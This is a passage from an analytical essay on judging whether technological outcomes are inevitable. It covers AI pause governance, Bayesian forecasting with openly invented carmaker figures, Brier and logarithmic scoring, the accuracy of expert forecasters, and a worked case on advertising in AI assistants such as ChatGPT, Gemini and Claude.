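This is decent evidence against assuming that a technology will catch up, but it is not strong evidence that AI wouldn't, because few of the technologies in the graphs had ever faced a ban. Whether AI would catch up depends a lot on what a pause would cover. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of Mechanize) reviews estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. The estimates range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. If a five-year pause stopped large training runs but not research, even the lowest rate would cut the requirement by a factor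 of 243 (3 to the power of 5). His proposed agreement therefore restricts some research as well as training.

A delay can also be valuable in itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. If people can't undo a technology once they have it, waiting preserves the choice to stop, which is valuable if they may yet learn that the technology is too dangerous. But people also learn less from systems they don't use. For this reason, the paper concludes that the public call in 2023 to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight.

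### What made restraint last, and what AI has

The rules that lasted mostly concerned things that are hard to hide. A reactor is a large building, and a drug advertisement is useless unless the public sees it. AI is also hard to hide in some ways. Peter Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But Korzekwa points out that an inspector may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. A finished model is also much easier to hide than a reactor, because a few chips can run it and the files for the largest openly available models, at about one terabyte, fit on a portable drive.

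Control is easier when there are few suppliers. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Vermeer stresses that efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on physical things such as nuclear material, unlike the failed American controls on encryption software. AI falls between the two, because a handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so governments could track new chips, but the finished product is software. Peter Barnett expects the chips to spread more widely unless governments act.

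Of the conditions that have held back other technologies, shared norms are the one AI most lacks. In Vermeer's view, the 1974 halt to DNA experiments worked because a small community of researchers agreed on a narrow set of safety risks. Every laboratory observed the halt, and Soviet scientists joined the consensus on what should replace it. AI researchers don't agree on the risks, and Vermeer observes that even many signatories of the 2023 call for a pause ignored it. Korzekwa adds that the taboo on geoengineering worked while the field was tiny, whereas many people have already invested their careers in AI. He also expects companies to capture more of AI's value than anyone could from nuclear power or geoengineering, which gives them a stronger incentive to develop it.

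Rivalry between countries is another difference. Germany did not endanger itself by closing its nuclear reactors while France kept its own, but a country that slowed its AI industry alone might. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that even an agreement between two countries works only while each has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. The terms also have to look fair, because rivals won't accept a deal that locks in one country's lead. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers draw this lesson from the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

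Restraint may also have to meet a higher standard for AI. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that stops nine plants out of ten prevents most of the waste. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, rules that restricted AI as successfully as existing rules have restricted nuclear power would still fail to prevent that danger.

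## Turning the evidence into forecasts that can be scored

The drug advertising and German reactor cases are evidence that law can block a profitable choice. But anyone planning around a new claim also needs a probability that it will come true, and later a way to check how good that forecast was.

Most of the steps use one invented example, and all the figures about carmakers below are made up. In it, somebody claims that carmakers will inevitably charge monthly fees for features the car already has, such as heated seats. A version of this claim that could be proved wrong is that at least four of a country's five largest carmakers will be charging such a fee on 31 December 2030.

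### Incentives with a common cause

The person making the claim lists four incentives. Fees bring in steady income. Investors pay more for shares in companies with steady income. A carmaker that refuses to charge fees will have less to spend on new models than its rivals. And it is cheaper to build every car the same way and unlock features later.

Suppose four incentives each have a 0.8 chance of being enough to bring about the outcome, independently of one another. The outcome then fails to occur only if all four fall short, which has a probability of 0.2 to the power of 4, or 0.0016. The outcome therefore has a probability of about 0.998, so calling it "inevitable" seems only slightly exaggerated.

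But all four incentives depend on buyers being willing to pay. If buyers refuse, the fees bring in no steady income, investors have nothing to reward, rivals gain no advantage, and nobody pays to unlock anything. Buyers' willingness to pay is a common cause, one underlying condition on which several apparently separate incentives depend. Suppose it has a probability of 0.7. If it holds, the incentives work as before, and if it doesn't, the outcome has a probability of only 0.1. The total is

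0.7 × 0.998 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73.

More incentives of the same kind would barely change the total. With a hundred of them, the 0.998 would become almost exactly 1, and the total would still be 0.73. Learning more about buyers could change it far more. If a survey justified raising the 0.7 to 0.9, the total would rise to 0.91.

The first calculation also assumed that any one incentive would be enough. If the outcome needed all four, and they had no common cause, its probability would be 0.8 to the power of 4, or 0.41. People who list incentives seldom say whether one would be enough or all are needed.

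Overlapping evidence misleads many people. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave laboratory participants pieces of information that partly repeated each other, and many treated the repetitions as new evidence. On a scale from 0 (allowing fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it), the median was 0.68, compared with 0.05 in a group whose information did not overlap. Raising average earnings from about 10 to 19 euros hardly helped, with the median at 0.65, but simplifying the task reduced it to 0. Hossain and Okui (2024) also found in their experiments, reported in *Belief formation under signal correlation*, that people consistently neglect correlation.

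Neither experiment was about incentives, so it is a guess that people make the same mistake with them. Still, the result for the simpler task is a good reason to write the causes down instead of weighing them all at once. A useful way to find a common cause is to ask which single piece of news would weaken several incentives together.

### From a base rate to a probability

Reasoning from causes can miss something important, so a forecaster should also work from past cases. Suppose the forecaster uses a fixed rule to select 20 cases in which companies could have started charging separately for something they used to include, and the practice spread to most of the market in 14 of them.

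The simple share is 14/20, or 0.70. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives (14 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 15/22, or 0.68. The rule follows from assuming that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. It makes little difference here but matters more when the record is short and unanimous. After three adoptions in three cases, the simple share is 1.00, while Laplace's rule gives 0.80. With only 20 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85.

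The forecaster can then adjust for what is known about carmakers in particular. Suppose aligned incentives were present in 90 percent of the adoptions and 60 percent of the non-adoptions. Out of 220 cases with the same base rate, 150 would end in adoption and 70 would not. Aligned incentives would be present in 135 of the 150 adoptions and 42 of the 70 non-adoptions, or 177 cases in all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, therefore gives a probability of adoption of 135/177, or about 0.76, when incentives are aligned.

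The same calculation is quicker in odds. The base rate is 15 to 7, and the evidence is 1.5 times as common among adoptions as among non-adoptions (0.9/0.6). Multiplying the two gives new odds of 22.5 to 7, which is again a probability of 0.76.

The increase is small because aligned incentives were also common in cases where adoption did not happen. To move from 0.68 to 0.99, a forecaster would need evidence about 46 times as common among adoptions as among non-adoptions. If aligned incentives were present in 90 percent of adoptions, they would have to be present in fewer than 2 percent of non-adoptions. People who argue that an outcome is inevitable usually focus on the incentives behind past successes, but it is more informative to count how often the same incentives were present and the outcome still failed to occur.

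It is easy to count the incentives twice at this point. If the rule for choosing the 20 cases required aligned incentives, they were present in all the adoptions and all the non-adoptions, so the ratio is 1 and the answer stays at 0.68. Multiplying by 1.5 would count the incentives again, because the base rate already includes them.

The other way to double-count is to treat each incentive as separate evidence. Suppose each of the four was present in 90 percent of adoptions and 60 percent of non-adoptions. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 (90/60) four times gives a probability of 0.92, but this is correct only if the incentives occurred independently among adoptions and among non-adoptions. If they always appeared together because they had a common cause, they count as one piece of evidence, so the odds should be multiplied by 1.5 only once, which gives 0.76.

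The two methods gave similar results, 0.73 and 0.76, only because the numbers are invented. In a real case they might give 0.95 and 0.60. The forecaster should then look for a common cause missing from the first calculation, or for a difference between the past cases and the new one, before considering an average.

### Checks before settling on a number

The first step is to list the common causes, because omitting one can distort every later step. Each cause needs its own probability, as buyers' willingness to pay did above.

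The forecaster should then name the most likely holdout and explain what would let it keep holding out. The claim about carmakers is still true with one holdout but false with two, so here the forecaster should name two. Suppose a family controls one company and another sells mainly to buyers who hate extra charges. If these two each have a two-thirds chance of charging fees, the other three each have a 0.9 chance, and all five decide independently, the probability that at least four charge is about 0.76. If closer study of the two likely holdouts lowered their chances to one half, it would drop to 0.61. Most of the uncertainty is about these two companies, so it makes sense to focus most of the research on them.

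Next, the forecaster should imagine that it is January 2031 and the claim has failed, and write short accounts of what might have caused the failure. Perhaps buyers rebelled, a law restricted the fees, or owners learned to unlock the features without paying. This exercise can reveal causes that a list of incentives leaves out, but a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. According to the blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, which summarises Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, when experts were asked to consider a range of scenarios before forecasting, the more open-minded ones became less accurate because they gave too much weight to unlikely scenarios. One safeguard is to give each account a probability and add them up, counting each failure only once. If the forecast is 0.76, the accounts should total 0.24. If they total 0.35, the forecast or some of the accounts' probabilities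 must change.

Conditional questions ask how likely the claim is to be true if some other event happens, and how likely if it doesn't. For carmakers, the answers might look like this.

| Event before the deadline | Chance of the event | Claim's chance if it happens | Claim's chance if it doesn't | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law restricts the fees | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Carmakers' borrowing costs double | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
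| The likeliest holdout gets a new chief executive | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The total in each row is the chance of the event times the claim's chance if the event happens, plus the chance of no event times the claim's chance without it. All three rows concern the same claim, so the totals should match, but the first differs from the other two. A forecaster who wants to keep 0.76 has to lower the chance of a law to about 0.13. If nothing justifies that change, 0.76 is too high.

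The gap between the two conditional chances also indicates what the outcome depends on. Here the gap is large for a law and small for a funding shock. An inevitable outcome would have a chance close to 1 in every row, whether or not the event happened. But the gap doesn't measure a law's effect, because legislatures tend to act when the public is already angry, and angry buyers might have stopped the fees without any law.

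Forecasting researchers already ask such questions about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records judged several risks under specified scenarios for AI progress. They also estimated the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

The last check is to choose some early indicators, with dates, and decide beforehand how much each will move the forecast. For example, one indicator might be that at least two of the five carmakers charge a monthly fee by the end of 2028. Suppose the forecaster gives this an 80 percent chance if the claim will come true and a 40 percent chance if it will fail. If it happens, the forecast rises from 0.76 to 0.87. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 0.52. Anyone who would count the indicator as support has to accept the fall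 as well, and writing both numbers down in advance makes it harder to explain away a result that goes against the claim.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the claim about carmakers fails, a forecast of 0.76 scores 0.76², or 0.58, and a forecast of 0.99 scores 0.98. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

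| Forecast | Brier, claim true | Brier, claim false | Logarithmic, claim true | Logarithmic, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 1.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |

The bolder forecast rightly scores better if the claim comes true, but forecasters should be judged on their average over many claims. If 76 percent of claims like this one come true, a forecaster who always says 0.76 will average 0.18 on the Brier score. One who always says 0.99 will average 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 0.50 every time, without learning anything about the subject. Saying 0.99 beats saying 0.76 only if more than 87.5 percent of such claims come true.

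Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². Its slope with respect to f is 2(f − p), which is zero only when f equals p, so reporting a probability above or below p makes the expected score worse.

The rules differ most in how they treat certainty. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 1 gives its failure a probability of 0. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) describe the result of being certain and wrong as "a loss of all credibility for eternity".

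That seemingly harsh result follows from what certainty means. Adding up logarithmic scores over many questions is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities the forecaster gave to what happened. If one of them is 0, the product is 0, however high the others are. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, multiplying odds of 1 to 0 by any likelihood ratio leaves them at 1 to 0, so a forecaster who is truly certain has said in advance that no evidence could change the forecast.

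Few people who call an outcome "inevitable" mean it literally. Tetlock and colleagues changed forecasts of 0 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.99 before computing logarithmic scores, partly because their answer scale had forced people to round. A tester can do the same, but asking the person for a number is better. Someone who refuses to risk $99 to win $1 on an outcome thinks it is less than 99 percent likely, unless they dislike betting or doubt the resolution criteria.

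One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. An event with a probability of 0.76 will fail to happen about one time in four, so one failure doesn't discredit the method. Twenty independent claims would be much stronger evidence. The chance of all twenty coming true would be about 82 percent if predictions of inevitability were right 99 percent of the time, but less than half a percent if they were right 76 percent of the time.

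### How technology forecasts have fared

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on quantitative methods were more accurate overall, but those based on expert opinion had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

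*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, in one set of technology forecasts, about 38 to 39 percent succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14 percent at longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2004 and 2016. Many of the failed forecasts may have been right about the technology but wrong about the date.

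Kott and Perconti's own result looks far better. They searched for publications from the 1990s that made specific predictions about military technology in 2020, and took 81 statements from five groups of sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored how far each statement had come true, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, such as sensors, and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles.

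Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent probably comes from the definition of success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by the deadline, or if somebody was selling it or using it even experimentally. They would count a technology that arrived fifteen years early as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how widely a technology was adopted, so their 76 percent applies to existence claims, not majority or universal ones. They also removed caveats from the forecasts and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted.

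In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. Albright's explanation is that falling costs and rising capabilities in computing were already visible in 1967. If so, AI forecasts may be more reliable when they extend a measured trend, but that advantage won't necessarily carry over to forecasts of what companies and governments do with the technology.

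Recent AI forecasts fit that pattern only in part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast a year ahead. The median forecast was mostly close on tests of AI ability. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. The median was much further off on effects outside the laboratory. It was too low for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion) and too high for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem (2 percent, against an actual share of about 0.6 percent).

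Even forecasts of AI ability missed badly over three years. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50.

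Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions have been resolved. On those, individual participants were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so asking several people for their probabilities is worth the small effort. Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks. Early indicators can therefore help correct a forecast about carmakers in 2030, but a forecaster's good record over three years is only weak evidence that their forecasts about 2100 are reliable.

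Longer forecasts can still have some skill. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead, about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would see their borders change. Such events are rare, so low Brier scores are easy to get and need a benchmark. On the nuclear questions, a forecaster who knew the overall rate in advance and always gave it as the answer would have scored about 0.08. Specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, the same benchmark was about 0.13, and specialists (0.097) did no better than the rest (0.092). On both topics, forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. The samples were small, with only 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997.

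A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend as much on the grading as on the forecaster's skill. Supporters of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 percent accuracy on a list of 147 predictions. The blogger Dan Luu graded the same list and got 7 percent. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, judges futurists in general more favorably. He commissioned a review of old non-fiction by three science-fiction writers. It found that about half of Isaac Asimov's and Arthur C. Clarke's predictions for thirty or more years ahead had come true, compared with about 35 percent of Robert Heinlein's. Neither Luu nor Karnofsky had resolution criteria written at the time of the predictions, so the results depend a good deal on how generously each grader read vague sentences.

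### Forecasters with one big theory

Tetlock's earlier and much larger study is the best evidence on how styles of reasoning affect accuracy. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he collected 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and world affairs. Most of the forecasts were for one to five years ahead. The experts were overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that events they were 90 percent sure of happened about 70 percent of the time.

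He sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, such as free markets, socialism or environmental collapse, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and hold each loosely. On an accuracy scale where the average expert scored 0, foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025, according to the blog summary of the book. The best statistical models scored 0.07, far above any group of people.

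Hedgehogs forecast less accurately within their own field than outside it, perhaps because knowing more gave them more material for defending their one theory. Foxes were more accurate within their own field. More famous experts were also slightly less accurate, and Tetlock thinks the media prefer confident people with a simple story.

The experts in the book had trouble beating simple extrapolation and informed outsiders, which is a lesser failing than doing no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. People often cite the book as proof of the latter, but Tetlock and colleagues reject that reading.

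Luu found something similar with a different method. He took well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and checked their old predictions. Those who applied a few big ideas to every subject generally did poorly, even when the ideas were correct. For example, computing did grow exponentially, but Kurzweil extended that pattern to life expectancy and many other subjects. Luu compared the futurists with successful forecasters, who knew their subjects in depth. He picked those forecasters from memory, so the comparison is weaker evidence than his finding about the futurists.

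The idea that companies follow incentives is largely correct, but somebody who applies it to every market is reasoning like one of Tetlock's hedgehogs. That is a reason to be wary of the forecast, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because Tetlock compared people rather than arguments, and foxes also reason about incentives. Hedgehogs may also have scored badly partly because they were too confident. If so, using the same theory with more modest probabilities would have hurt their scores less.

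### Whether anyone has scored claims about incentives

Nobody seems to have collected predictions based on aligned incentives and scored them as a group. The closest work is a series of studies by Kesten Green, who tested whether game theorists could predict decisions in real conflicts. Their forecasts are a reasonable stand-in because game theorists infer what each side will do from what it stands to gain.

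The first test, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), found that game theorists did better than people using unaided judgement. That advantage disappeared when Green added more conflicts, including three of types that game theory experts preferred. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), 23 game theorists made 102 forecasts about eight conflicts and got 31 percent right, while students with no special method got 32 percent right. When other students acted out the conflicts in assigned roles, 62 percent of their decisions matched what had happened.

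Past cases helped as well. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), found that experts who systematically compared each conflict with similar ones were right 45 percent of the time, against one in three for game theorists and for experts without a formal method. This gives some support to starting from a comparison set. The role-playing result suggests that people's reactions to each other contain information that a list of their interests leaves out.

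Eight conflicts are a small sample, and a dispute between a few parties is probably harder to predict than the spread of a profitable product among many companies. In an example closer to markets, the median forecaster in the AI survey expected the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, to reach 62 percent by the end of 2025. It reached 82 percent. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found that many had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Companies may well have had this incentive, but the forecasters overrated it.

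A proper study of how often inevitability arguments turn out to be right would be fairly cheap. Researchers could search newspapers and company statements from, say, 2005 to 2015 for predictions that profit or competition made a commercial outcome inevitable. They would have to choose the cases and write the resolution criteria before looking up what happened. Until somebody does this, forecasters have no measured success rate for such arguments and must build each probability from its own comparison set.

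## A worked test: advertising in AI assistants

Advertising in AI assistants is a good case for trying the whole procedure, because people made predictions about it before 2026 and the companies have since acted. The loose claim is that all assistants will inevitably carry advertisements. To make this testable, we can say that an assistant carries advertising if someone other than its owner pays to have a message shown in it, at least to people who use it for free. Commissions on purchases and advertisements for the assistant itself don't count.

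### What people predicted before 2026

Four incentives came up repeatedly. The first was the cost of computing. In August 2025 Elon Musk told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, his company's assistant, and that this would help pay for expensive chips. Second, most users paid nothing. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 5 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a subscription. Third, conversations looked valuable to advertisers, since someone who asks which running shoes suit flat feet may be about to buy a pair. Fourth, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, needed investors to fund enormous spending on data centres, and those investors would expect revenue from all its users.

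Only two of these predictions had a date. Leaked OpenAI projections from 2025 put revenue from "free user monetization" at $1 billion in 2026 and nearly $25 billion in 2029. On 8 December 2025 the trade magazine Adweek reported, citing anonymous ad buyers, that Google had told clients to expect ads in its Gemini app in 2026. Google executives publicly denied the report the same day, according to PPC Land.

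Some signs pointed the other way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. On 2 December 2025 he declared an internal "code red" that halted OpenAI's work on advertising, according to PPC Land. OpenAI was worried about Google's progress and wanted its staff to improve ChatGPT instead. Competition delayed advertising in this case, although people usually list it as a reason to sell advertisements.

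### What the companies did

The delay was short. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on 16 January 2026, announced tests of advertising for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The advertisements would be labelled, would appear below the answers and would not influence them. OpenAI ruled out advertisements near subjects such as health and politics, and promised to always offer a paid plan without advertisements.

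The tests began on 9 February. Advertisers paid $60 for every thousand times an advertisement appeared and had to commit at least $200,000. By 26 March revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year. By 31 August the rate was $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and small businesses could buy advertisements themselves. On 21 October OpenAI announced an expansion to a total of 89 countries and said it had more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83, but the figures it reports, 26 new countries and 63 existing ones, add up to 89.

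An annualised rate of $1 billion doesn't mean that OpenAI will earn $1 billion from advertising in 2026. If the rate grew by a constant percentage each day between 26 March and 31 August, advertisers paid about $170 million over those five months. To reach $1 billion for the calendar year, the annualised rate would have to average about $2.5 billion from September to December. That is possible because the number of advertisers rose fivefold between late August and October, but many of the new ones are probably small. The leaked projection was right that OpenAI would start earning money from free users in 2026, but its figure may still prove too high.

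Anthropic instead pledged on 4 February, five days before OpenAI's tests began, to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertisements. It explained that many conversations are sensitive or deeply personal. If a user can't sleep, for example, Anthropic argued that an assistant without advertising would look for the cause, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also feared that advertising would reward it for keeping people in conversation longer, and that the pressure would grow once revenue targets depended on advertising. It did not make the pledge permanent, and promised only to be open about its reasons if it ever needed to "revisit this approach".

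Perplexity, which sells an AI search assistant, had already tried advertising and given it up. It began showing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 and stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025. In February 2026 its executives told the Financial Times that they were phasing out ads because they could make people doubt the answers.

Google has moved quickly on advertising in one product and slowly in another. AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, carries advertisements in a growing list of countries. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) lists ten additions in October, including India, Canada and Nigeria, with Britain, Brazil and Mexico due by the end of the year. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that Google also changed its privacy policy so that information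 from a user's Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape those advertisements if the user has connected those apps.

The Gemini app still has no advertisements, but it probably will soon. In April 2026 Google's chief business officer said the company was open to the idea. On 1 December the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed that Google was hiring an engineering director to build advertising into the app. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, describes models that would combine clues from several messages to predict when a user might want to buy something. After the Bureau contacted Google, the company replaced "Ads" with "Monetization" in the job title but did not change the description. Google has not given a launch date. If the app still has no advertisements by 31 December, the buyers who spoke to Adweek will have been wrong about the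 year, and anyone who gave their prediction a 90 percent chance will have a Brier score of 0.81.

| Assistant | Advertisements inside it | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Since 2023, when its name was Bing Chat |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | Announced 16 January 2026, began 9 February 2026 |
| Gemini app (Google) | Not yet | Plans denied 8 December 2025, job listing revealed 1 December 2026 |
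| Meta AI (Meta) | None when Meta last set out its plans, but conversations help to target advertisements elsewhere | Policy announced 1 October 2025, in force 16 December 2025 |
| Grok (xAI) | Planned, launch unconfirmed | Plan announced August 2025 |
| Perplexity | Withdrawn | Began November 2024, withdrawal confirmed February 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No | Pledge of 4 February 2026 |

The entries for Meta AI and Grok rest on statements from 2025, and either company may have started since.

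### Which versions of the claim came true

The existence claim, that some assistant would carry advertising, is true. Microsoft was putting advertisements in Bing Chat by March 2023, so anyone who predicted this in 2025 was predicting something that had already happened.

The universal claim is false so far, because Claude has no ads and Perplexity has removed its own. Even if every company adopted advertising, users could still avoid it as long as OpenAI keeps its promise to sell an ad-free plan.

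Whether the majority claim holds depends on what a tester counts, so someone who chose the definition after seeing the table could get either answer. Two of the seven assistants in the table definitely carry advertisements. Meta AI and Grok might too, which would make four, a bare majority. Counting AI Mode as Google's assistant raises the certain total to three, and also counting Meta, because it uses conversations to choose the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, raises it to four. But that version of the claim is much looser than a prediction that assistants would carry advertisements.

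Counting users is no easier. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. Meta claimed the same number for Meta AI in May 2025. The other four assistants are much smaller. If the three largest have roughly equal numbers of users, assistants with advertising have about a third of all users if only ChatGPT carries advertisements, and about two thirds if either Gemini or Meta AI does too.

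That estimate probably understates ChatGPT's share, because a weekly count leaves out people who use it once or twice a month. It also counts someone who taps Meta AI once in WhatsApp the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. ChatGPT received about 65 percent of visits to chatbot websites in January 2026, according to the web analytics company Similarweb, so most use of assistants may well take place on a service that sells advertising. Not all of those visitors see ads, since OpenAI doesn't show them to subscribers to its more expensive plans or to anyone it believes is under 18.

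The inevitability argument therefore predicted the direction of change better than its extent. It was right that the largest assistant would soon sell advertising, but it gave no reason to expect that two of the seven companies would refuse, or that Google, which earns more from advertising than any other company, would leave its main assistant without ads for so long.

### Whether the incentives were shared

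All seven companies pay for computing and have investors or shareholders. But the four incentives all come from having a large audience that doesn't pay. Such an audience makes computing costs hard to recover from subscriptions, creates the conversations that advertisers want to appear in, and gives investors a reason to ask why most users bring in no revenue. A company without this audience has much less to gain from advertising, however high its other costs are.

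OpenAI has a large audience for advertising. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that 20 percent of ChatGPT's users show "commercial intent", which would be about 200 million people a week. OpenAI describes advertising as a way to pay for free access and as one part of its business, alongside subscriptions and sales to companies.

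Anthropic earns its money mainly from businesses and subscribers. By February 2026, two of its products for programmers and office workers, Claude Code and Cowork, had brought in at least $1 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT*. OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion, spread over a billion weekly users, is about a dollar per user per year. If Claude had 100 million free users and Anthropic could earn the same from each, advertising would bring in $100 million a year. Anthropic would lose that much if the advertisements reduced revenue from Claude Code and Cowork by a tenth.

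Businesses might not leave over advertisements that only free users see, so the loss could be much smaller. The gain could also be much larger, since Meta earns about $50 a year from each daily user and OpenAI has been selling advertisements for less than a year. If Anthropic could earn $10 a year from each of 100 million free users, it would be turning down $1 billion a year. The pledge has cost Anthropic little so far, which makes it a better example of divergence than of restraint, much like Apple's rule on tracking. Anthropic may still be sincere about trust, but we can't tell from the evidence whether it is acting on principle or interest while both favour the same choice.

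Anthropic has also tried to profit from the difference. It launched the pledge alongside a Super Bowl commercial in which an AI therapist interrupts a man's questions about his mother to promote a dating site. Such a niche can last if enough customers dislike advertising and can tell which assistant has none. OpenAI's early results suggest that this group may be small. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that the tests had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. But OpenAI has an interest in that finding and chose the measures itself, and six weeks is too short to show whether trust declines slowly.

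Perplexity is a harder case for the inevitability argument. It had free users, high computing costs, investors and an audience that often asked about products, so all four incentives applied to it. However, its advertisements had earned very little, so it gave up little income by dropping them. A small company may also not attract enough advertisers to learn whether the business would work at scale. Perplexity's reversal therefore shows that a company can decide to stop advertising, but not that it would give up a large income to do so.

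Google has the audience and the sales staff to put advertisements in the Gemini app, but it waited. It could wait because its search engine pays for the app, and the app was competing with ChatGPT for users who might have disliked advertisements. Google may now have less reason to wait. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) links the new plans to AI searches earning less than traditional ones. If people move from the search engine to the app, Google loses advertising revenue unless the app has advertisements too.

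### Regional exceptions

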